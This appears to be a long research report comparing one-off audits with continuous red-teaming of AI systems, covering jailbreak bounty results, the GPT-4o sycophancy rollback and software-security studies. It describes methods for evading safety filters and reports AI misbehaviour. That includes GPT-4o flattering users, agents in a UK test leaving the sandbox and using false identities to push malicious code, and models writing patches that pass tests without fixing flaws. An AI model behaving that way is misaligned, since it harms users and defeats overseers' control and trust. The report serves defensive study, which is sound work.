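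None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. One seemed to, but only because a bug in the surrounding software let it send up to 128 tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. Many of the other high scores came from exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points without being very useful.

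The prototype was too strict to use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. In an automated test that covered only chemical weapons, it blocked over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype but had not yet attacked this version.

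### Four later versions

Anthropic has since run bounties on four versions with low refusal rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a serious break as a single attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table sets the oldest design's compute use at 100.

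| Design | Testers' queries | Serious breaks | Breaks per million queries | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Internal probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

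Anthropic built the second design in response to attacks that testers had found. Some scattered a harmful request across harmless material, and others disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that checked it without the question. The new filter checks the question and answer together. Few published accounts link testers' findings to a repair this clearly.

The next two changes were mainly meant to reduce compute. In the third design, a small filter screens all traffic and passes about 10% to a larger one. In the fourth, a probe screens traffic by reading the protected model's internal activity, which takes almost no compute, and passes on about 5.5%. The bounties served as regression tests to check that these lighter designs were not noticeably easier to break.

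The latest design refuses 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come before the new designs, although the two papers used different samples of traffic and covered different topics. The figures also include correct refusals of harmful requests, so they are not false refusal rates.

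The fall in serious breaks is encouraging but is based on very few events. Testers found one break in 198,000 queries on the latest design, compared with about four expected at the first design's rate. If the two designs were equally strong and breaks occurred independently, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in seven.

Anthropic also changed the test for the last two designs. It raised the top bounty to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal jailbreaks, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the testers more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement. The protected model changed too, though the researchers doubt this mattered much for the first comparison.

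The time testers needed to break each design did not rise steadily. On the first design, testers found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. The only such attack on the second design took 100 hours. Serious breaks of the third took 33 hours on average. The fourth and latest design was the hardest to break per query. Testers attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours in total, but the one person who broke it took 30 hours.

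### Expert time in the UK institute's tests

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have timed how long they take to break the safeguards of several companies. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and over seven hours in the second. They have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested.

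The institute's Xander Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). The team broke the first system with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the work of inventing that attack. For the second system, the team had to develop a new attack. The 40-fold increase therefore compares using an existing attack with inventing one. If somebody published the new attack, the next person might also need only minutes to break the second system.

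Better repairs are one possible reason for the increase. UK AISI credits companies' greater efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks, along with new safety training and extra monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers. These changes happened together, so the two times can't be used to work out how much each contributed. The institute does not name the systems or say that one company made both, so the second system may not be a repaired version of the first.

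Less skilled testers are unlikely to explain the longer times. Davies says the team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, which should have shortened the times. The models' greater general ability does not explain much either. In data from the 2025 agent competition, differences in models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

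The evidence fits targeted investment better than a general increase in resistance. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A general increase should have made jailbreaks for other harms harder too. Jailbreak times also differed between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours for their latest models.

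Expert hours may soon be a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An automated attack may take little of an expert's time but many queries and much computing power.

### The price of an attack

Repeated outside testing gives good evidence that some companies have made certain attacks take more effort. Successful attacks may also be less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues used two of the attacks on the older filters while testing Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A novice who cannot recognise wrong answers would find such a jailbreak much less useful. But seven hours is only one working day for an expert, and later users need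 almost no effort to reuse an attack that transfers or spreads online.

The same tests cannot show that no fault remains. Kaur's point that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial applies here, so the number of testers matters more than the number of queries. Suppose the 183 active testers of the first Constitutional Classifiers were a random sample of possible attackers and worked independently. None found a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of

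$$\frac{3}{183} \approx 1.6\%$$

on the share of such attackers who would find one with similar effort. Out of 1,000 attackers, as many as 16 might succeed, and one would be enough if that person shared the method.

The testers were also not a random sample, because Anthropic chose them partly for their ethical judgement. Anyone who expected to earn more than the bounty by keeping a jailbreak secret had a reason not to report it. Other attackers may have better tools. In the bounty on the third filter design, testers made 569,000 queries and none found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

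## Failures found after release, and what older software shows

In competitions and bounty programs, people deliberately try to make a system fail, but a released system can also fail in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive eagerness to please sycophancy. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after the release began. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed the company's tests.

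The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model during training according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, this was an emergent vulnerability in the training process.

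Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests that mostly dealt with malicious users. Experts talked to the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it. The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few experts' unease and decided to release the new version.

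The trial with users judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings the update had used to train it. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trial whether or not its answers were good for them.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

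Sycophancy was a known risk, not an unknown unknown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had a section against it. OpenAI's staff had also been discussing the risk for some time. A single audit before release could have caught the fault if it had included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI was less prepared for how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. No test of the model alone would have revealed this change in use, which made sycophancy more dangerous.

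OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which should help prevent the same failure. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good. This second change may do more against unfamiliar failures, because a person can sense that something is wrong before anyone knows how to measure it. But it will probably delay some harmless updates too, and OpenAI did not report how often its experts had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine.

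### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

Safety testers can be surprised too. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

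The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure everything the models could do. It did not expect the agents to use the connection against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. The arrangement had become a fixed safeguard, which failed because the models changed.

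The first of these actions took place on 25 July. On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alarm led them to one run, and they found the other nine only by going through the records of all 122. Monitoring of the agents as they worked could have caught the behaviour sooner, but the institute had none for this test.

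It is now limiting what its test networks can reach, requiring staff to justify any internet access, and introducing real-time monitoring and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In some runs, a faulty task description had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task, but agents with correct instructions sometimes went beyond it too. The network limits are the most general of these repairs, since they work without anyone predicting what an agent will try.

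Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. These runs don't show how often the model would act this way in ordinary use. The public cannot use the configuration the institute tested, and it is unclear when the agents understood that their targets were real. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and followed.

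### Rescorla's argument about security flaws

OpenAI and the institute each found a fault, dealt with it and changed their procedures. It is too early to tell whether many years of such work make AI systems safer. The longer record of conventional software is less encouraging than one might expect.

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether the effort of finding and publishing security flaws is worthwhile. When a company publishes a flaw along with its fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, and many users take months to install the fix. Publication therefore causes some attacks. If the discoverer keeps quiet, there may be no attacks unless an attacker finds the same flaw independently.

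Let $p$ be the probability that an attacker does so. Let $C_{\text{public}}$ be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, and $C_{\text{private}}$ the cost of any attacks that happen while only attackers know of the flaw. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

$$p\,(C_{\text{private}} + C_{\text{public}}) > C_{\text{public}}.$$

If secret attacks would do a tenth as much damage as public ones, $p$ has to be above $1/1.1$, or about 91%. Such a high probability is plausible only if the software has few flaws left, so that different people keep finding the same ones. In that case, the rate of new discoveries should also fall as a program gets older.

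Rescorla used a US government database of flaws to test whether the rate of discovery falls over time. Regressions showed no significant trend for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Rescorla also grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. A curve fitted to all 1,391 usable flaws sloped downwards, but this method exaggerates the decline. Even on that curve, it would take almost three years to find half of the flaws.

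These results show only that a constant rate of discovery was compatible with the data, which were full of errors and did not record how hard anyone had searched. They don't show that finding flaws is useless. When a critic replied on a mailing list that different people do tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla answered that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

Rescorla's argument has two limits that matter for AI. He was writing about new examples of known kinds of flaw, and thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. The calculation also changes if a company can fix a flaw without revealing it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can often do this, as OpenAI did when it updated the Atlas agent before describing the attack.

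### OpenBSD and Firefox

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's doubt on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if OpenBSD did not improve, other systems presumably would not either. Their study covered 15 versions and the period from May 1998 to November 2005. They searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each of 140 flaws had first appeared.

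Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. But it took at least 2.6 years to find half of these flaws. A statistical model that fitted the data estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period, which implies that about 40 remained.

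This is evidence that a system can improve under continued scrutiny, but that improvement is slow. Ozment had predicted a faster decline from a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. OpenBSD's developers had audited its security extensively shortly before the study period, yet people kept finding flaws for years afterwards.

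The study's weakness is that nobody measured the effort spent looking, and reports would also have fallen if fewer people had been looking. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of security fixes for the Mozilla software, which includes Firefox, and for the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. A falling count may therefore reflect a smaller workforce.

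In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox, analysing 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines of code generally fell from one release to the next. The figure for newly written code showed no clear trend, so developers had not necessarily learned to write safer code. The systems improved mainly because people kept repairing the old code. Recent releases may also look better than they are, because flaws often stay hidden for years. In OpenBSD, a tenth of the flaws lasted more than seven years.

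### Continuous fuzzing

These studies counted flaws that people found by many methods and at irregular times. Google's OSS-Fuzz service is closer to continuous testing. Since 2016 it has run fuzzers around the clock on open-source programs and their latest changes. Zhu and Böhme examined about 23,000 of its bug reports in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) and found that recent changes to the code had introduced 77% of the bugs. A newly added project typically produced two or three reports a day at first, then a steady three or four a week.

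A single test, however thorough, could have found only the bugs in the initial burst, because most of the later ones did not exist yet. This supports testing after every change, but it doesn't show that machines have to keep testing between changes.

Years of fuzzing can still leave many bugs undiscovered. In *Myths in R2Land*, the programmer known as pancake (2026) describes maintaining radare2, a tool of over a million lines of code for analysing other programs. pancake had fuzzed it for years and, early in 2026, had fixed all the bugs that an OpenAI tool found. In October, a scanner from Anthropic produced 372 more reports, and pancake tested them and found no false positives. A tester who keeps the same tools needs sharply more effort to find each new bug, but a new tool can reduce that effort again.

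### Repairs to code and repairs to models

Flaws in software become fewer over time because repairs last. A programmer who fixes a flaw usually changes only a few lines, and the study of Firefox cites earlier work showing that security patches are even more localised than other patches. At least 61% of the code in the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied was unchanged from the first, so a flaw removed from that code was likely to stay removed.

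Repairs to an AI model are rarely so local or exact. Training changes weights that the model uses for many tasks, which is how an attempt to make better use of feedback could alter GPT-4o's response to an angry user. A programmer can check a repair by rerunning the input that crashed the program, but a single refusal from a model is weak evidence that a repair worked.

OpenAI did have one exact repair, which was to restore the earlier GPT-4o. But this also removed any improvements in the update, and it would not have helped if the earlier version had the same fault. Developers also tend to replace models within months. OpenBSD's old flaws took years to decline, and a model that is on the market for six months is replaced too soon for a similar decline.

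The comparison works better for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that decides which files an agent may open. Companies that host their own models also have an advantage over the software makers of 2004. They can replace a model for every user within about a day, as OpenAI did, without waiting for millions of people to install a patch.

### The gap between finding and fixing

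Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone repairs it, and AI has made finding flaws much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself, reports flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain them, and keeps a public ledger of its findings.

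In November, the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. The ledger listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck also noted that Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

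The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) publishes its totals shows where the findings pile up. These are the figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without such a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

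The outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how fast it can report them. Maintainers' capacity to fix flaws is another limit. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic as early as May to report flaws more slowly. Radare2's security policy promises to fix any known flaw within 24 hours, but one person maintains the program as a hobby, and 372 reports arrived in one email. Mozilla, which had far more capacity, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single version of Firefox. pancake estimates that this was about two months' work for more than 100 developers.

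The ledger's figure of 217 exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws on the same date. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026) reported a similar mismatch around the start of September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Over the next two months, the dashboard's count rose by about 200 and the ledger's by 15.

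Even the 12% figure (629 out of 5,087) doesn't measure the share of flaws that maintainers will eventually fix. The number of reported flaws in the ledger had more than doubled since Garrity's review, so most had been there for about two months or less, and maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. Some reports also don't call for a security fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

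The counts also leave out some of what Glasswing has achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without any entry in the ledger. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. But a patch protects only the users who have installed it, and the dashboard does not count them.

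AI could also write the repairs, but the results so far are mixed. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws in 2026. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few patches succeeded. The models often closed some routes to a flaw and left others open, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Until they do, skilled people will have to check the repairs, and extra testing will mostly add to the flaws waiting to be fixed.

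### Failures that nobody notices or reports

Published failures are a biased sample of all failures. Somebody has to encounter a failure, recognise it and decide to make it public, and each step favours some kinds of failure over others. Hundreds of millions of people could see that GPT-4o had started to flatter them. If an update had made the model slightly worse at advising people with a rare disease, few users would have encountered the fault, and fewer still would have known the advice was wrong.

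Suppose a product has 20 conspicuous faults and 80 subtle ones. If the public hears of 90% of the conspicuous faults and 5% of the subtle ones, it will know of 18 conspicuous faults and four subtle ones. Someone who studied only the published cases would conclude that over 80% of faults are conspicuous, when the true share is 20%. They would probably also overrate monitoring after release, because the faults that monitoring missed are the least likely to become public.

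Security researchers have long struggled with this. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006), an analysis of the main public list of software flaws, warned that its data came from an "uncontrolled population" of researchers with different goals and interests. Steven Christey argued in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (2006) that a long history of bugs does not make a product less secure today than its rivals. Christey recommended asking who had examined the product, how thoroughly they had done so and how complex the remaining flaws were. Likewise, a company that publishes many failures of its AI models may have worse models, or it may search harder and be more open about the results.

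Examining records that nobody has complained about can reduce this bias. The UK institute found nine of its ten problem runs this way, and it is now checking its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Developers could also review a random sample of ordinary conversations, within the limits of users' privacy. Reviewers would still overlook failures they did not recognise, but they would no longer depend on a user to complain.

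## One-off audits and continuous testing compared

A company could review a random sample of conversations once, every month or all the time. People discussing audits and continuous testing often confuse how often to test with three separate decisions: whether testers adapt their attacks, who does the testing, and whether anyone has to fix what the testers find.

### Frequency, adaptation, testers and repairs

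Developers can combine these choices in almost any way. A developer that runs the same list of attacks every night tests continuously, but its attacks never adapt. CAISI's agent-hijacking study used attacks adapted to a single version of one model and had no repair stage. OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute combined outside testers, adaptive attacks, weekly meetings and repairs, so its results do not show which of these helped most.

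Companies can also run audits internally. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes auditors inside a company who report directly to its board. Their unrestricted access to internal information is meant to make their checks deeper and more continuous than most outside ones. Outside audits can also be ongoing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessments, includes "continuous, risk-responsive assurance".

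Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to rank each finding, fix it where necessary and check that the fix has caused no new problems. They write that without these steps, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". An annual audit that leads to prompt repairs may protect users better than nightly tests whose results nobody reads.

None of the experiments, competitions or developers' accounts described so far compares a one-off audit with continuous testing while keeping effort and all other conditions the same. The closest is the 20-round experiment by Wallace, Williams and colleagues, but it measured how useful the workers' sentences were for training, not how many faults the workers found.

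### How long a fault stays hidden

Without such a study, a simple model can at least show when frequency should matter. Suppose that new faults arrive evenly over time, that tests take place every $T$ months, and that each test finds a given fault with probability $d$, whatever happened in earlier tests. A new fault waits $T/2$ months on average for its first test. It takes $1/d$ tests on average to find the fault, and each test after the first adds another $T$ months. The mean delay to discovery is therefore

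$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{d}-1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A yearly audit that catches 80% of faults ($d=0.8$) takes nine months on average to find a given fault. Monthly tests that each catch only 30% ($d=0.3$) take about 2.8 months.

But the monthly tests probably also take more effort. The audit leaves 20% of the faults undiscovered, while 12 monthly tests leave $0.7^{12}$, or about 1.4%, of those present from the start. If every hour of testing has the same chance of exposing a given fault, the monthly programme would need about 2.7 times as many hours a year. The table compares the mean delays at equal effort.

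| Hours of testing per year | One yearly audit | Monthly tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enough for one audit to find 80% of faults | 9.0 months | 7.5 months |
| 2.7 times as many | 6.2 months | 2.8 months |

Spreading the hours over the year shortens the average time to find a fault by only a month and a half with the smaller budget, but by over three months with the larger one. The gain is greater with the larger budget because even a perfect yearly audit leaves new faults undiscovered for six months on average. Testing more often therefore matters most to developers who already test enough to find most faults.

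The calculation also assumes that testers can divide their work into small pieces without loss, which is often untrue. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of the most serious risks. That is about a month of work, so a team that ran such an evaluation every month would have no time between evaluations.

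Faults that arrive with updates call for different timing. Suppose a developer updates a model every three months and tests each update before release. Any fault that the test finds never reaches users, so the average time a fault spends in the released product is only

$$T\left(\frac{1}{d}-1\right).$$

If each test finds 80% of faults, this is about three weeks, but the developer must pay for four full audits a year. If it divides the hours of one audit among the four updates, the average rises to about six months, which is still shorter than the seven and a half months for monthly tests with the same total hours. A developer with a small budget may gain more by testing before each update than by testing every month.

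All these figures hold only if every test has some chance of finding the fault. Now suppose 40 of every 100 faults are of a kind that no test looks for, so $d=0$ for them. More frequent testing will find the other 60 sooner but will never find the 40. The developer could not tell from its records that it was missing them, because the average delay for the faults it did find would still be 2.8 months.

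Testing more often helps with those 40 faults only once a new tester or method can find them. If a new method has a 30% chance of finding each fault each time it is used, and the developer uses it once a year, the mean delay is 34 months, whereas before the faults were never found. If the developer uses it every month, the mean delay is again 2.8 months.

### How a team comes to share blind spots

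A fault can stay at $d=0$ for years if everyone who tests the system has the same gap in their knowledge. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who do red teaming have limited expertise in language, culture, history, law and ethics. They also write that most AI experts overlook the risk from insiders, and that many tests examine the model without the product around it. A team with limited legal expertise could test every day and still not notice that an assistant's legal advice was wrong in another country.

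Experience can widen the gap. A team that has found many attacks through email will build tools for email, turn its discoveries into regression tests and hire people who are good at finding more. Each step is reasonable, and the steady findings make the team look successful. But this investment in email leaves less time for a route that has never produced a finding because nobody has tried it. A safeguard's designers may have a related problem, since they know what it is supposed to stop and naturally test that.

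People also influence one another. Majumdar and colleagues recount that shortly before the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Israeli intelligence analysts reportedly agreed unanimously that Arab troop movements were no threat. Israeli intelligence later set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions. An AI developer could ask one tester to assume that the team's list of risks is wrong and look for something missing from it.

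A larger team does not remove a blind spot that all its members share. Suppose a system has 100 faults and each of five testers finds 50. If the testers search independently, together they will miss about three. If instead all five are blind to the same 40 faults, and each still finds 50 of the other 60, together they will find practically all of the 60 but none of the 40.

Comparing the testers' lists could even mislead the developer. Any two of the lists would have about 42 faults in common, and the capture–recapture method would put the total at

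$$\frac{50\times 50}{42}\approx 60.$$

The developer would conclude that the testers had found almost everything, when they had missed 40 faults.

Outsiders can help if they bring different knowledge. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify emerging risks. But an outside firm full of former AI developers who use the usual benchmarks may have much the same blind spots as the company's own team. Rules about qualifications can also exclude people with different knowledge. The EU code's examples of suitable expertise include a doctorate, a published evaluation method and three years of relevant work. These criteria make sense for a study of biological weapons, but the Melbourne lawyer who topped the original Arena competition might not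 have met them.

### The case for audits

Independence is the strongest reason for an outside audit. Employees may hesitate to delay a release their managers want, and the public has little reason to trust a company's own results. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, evaluators should be free from a developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on these models, has proposed scoring evaluators on their independence and qualifications. Financial independence is hard to achieve when the audited company pays the auditor, and *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses alternatives.

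An audit can also give specialists several weeks to understand one system and combine its small flaws, as CAISI's testers did with ChatGPT Agent. Because the version stays fixed, they can pool the results of all their trials.

A fixed scope makes results comparable. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from several countries gave two AI agents the same tasks in nine languages to see whether the agents would help with fraud or leak sensitive information. The institutes defined a pass in advance and counted refusing a harmless task as a failure. They could not have compared the languages this way if each tester had invented their own attacks.

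Making the results comparable also limited what the exercise could find. Of the 158 tasks, 148 came from existing public datasets, and only the ten from Kenya were new. Such an exercise can show that an agent handles a known risk worse in Telugu than in French, but it is unlikely to reveal a risk that nobody has described. Familiar tasks were still a reasonable choice, because the institutes were mainly trying to improve their testing methods.

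Audits also help to hold companies to account. A dated, signed report on a named version lets a regulator or customer check later what the company knew when it released the product. In a continuous programme, the company may repair each fault as soon as testers find it and leave no public record. That is good for users in the short term, but outsiders cannot tell how serious the faults were or how many remain.

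### The case for continuous testing

An audit report starts to go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. In the programs that OSS-Fuzz tested, most bugs had come from recent changes. A new tool or a longer memory can also change what an agent can do, even if the model stays the same.

Attackers change their techniques too, and defences that stop known attacks often fail against new ones. An audit can include adaptive attackers, but they can use only the techniques available at the time. A continuous programme can try a technique from a newly published paper the same week.

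Continuous testing also makes it easier to check repairs. Testers who stay with a system remember how their attack worked and can try variations on the repaired version, while a new auditor has to learn the system first. The proportional gain from continuous testing is largest when repairs are quick. If a repair takes two weeks, a fault in the model above stays in place for about nine and a half months with yearly audits and a little over three months with monthly tests. If repairs take a year, it stays for 21 months with yearly audits and almost 15 with monthly tests, and the developer would do better to hire people to fix faults.

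Continuous programmes can easily become routine, and a team may then take a lack of new findings as proof of safety. Long contact with a system can also make testers adopt its designers' assumptions.

Some proposals try to combine the advantages of both. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, defines an embedded evaluation as one in which independent outsiders get "employee-like access" to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Embedded evaluators could examine models that the company uses only internally and read its incident records. A tester with access only to the finished product would see neither.

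The details are still undecided. The AI Office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on how long such evaluations should last, what evaluators may publish and when a company may delay publication. The workshop may also cover rotating evaluators and requiring a break between jobs, since outsiders who work alongside employees for a long time could lose some of their independence. Rotation would also bring in people with different blind spots, though each newcomer would have to learn the system from scratch.

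### What companies promise about unknown risks

After the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, 12 companies published safety frameworks, policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined whether these policies include a search for risks that nobody has identified yet. They work for SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, or did during the study.

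The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention a practice, 10% that it barely acknowledged it, and 100% that it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

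Every company scored between 0% and 10% on the criterion for finding unknown risks. Amazon and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a process designed to discover new categories of risk. The table gives the overall scores and the scores for risk identification, which also covers known risks and modelling how they could cause harm.

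| Company | Overall | Risk identification |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The overall scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%. On risk identification, it would have scored 47%. However, no company had a good practice for searching for unknown risks that the others could copy.

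The study measured what companies promise in writing, not what they do. Microsoft scored 7% for risk identification, yet its red team had built a working phone-scam system to explore a harm that no benchmark covered. Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in 2022 but received no credit for it because its framework did not mention it. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Some of the policies have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

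The result therefore shows that the companies had not committed to looking for unknown risks, though they may still have looked. A company under pressure to release a model could cancel an open-ended search without breaking any promise, and outsiders would probably never know. Seven of the 12 also scored zero on internal audit, so those companies may have had nobody whose job was to notice a cancelled search.

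### What the European Union requires

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models now have a stronger reason to search for unknown risks. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The EU code describes how to meet these duties. Developers do not have to sign it, but Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those who don't are expected to meet the duties in another way.

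The code combines audits with continuous testing:

| When | What a company that signs the code has to do |
|---|---|
| Throughout the model's life | Run lighter evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, such as a date, a stage of training or a wider release |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment, normally with independent outside evaluators |
| Before releasing a change that undermines its earlier safety argument | Repeat the full assessment where the old one no longer applies, and update its report to the AI Office |
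| After release | Monitor the model and give enough outside evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Send the AI Office an updated report, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed |

Full evaluations under the code must include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is close to the commitment that Stelling and colleagues found missing from companies' frameworks. The code does not specify how much open-ended testing is enough or how different the testers should be from the developer's own staff.

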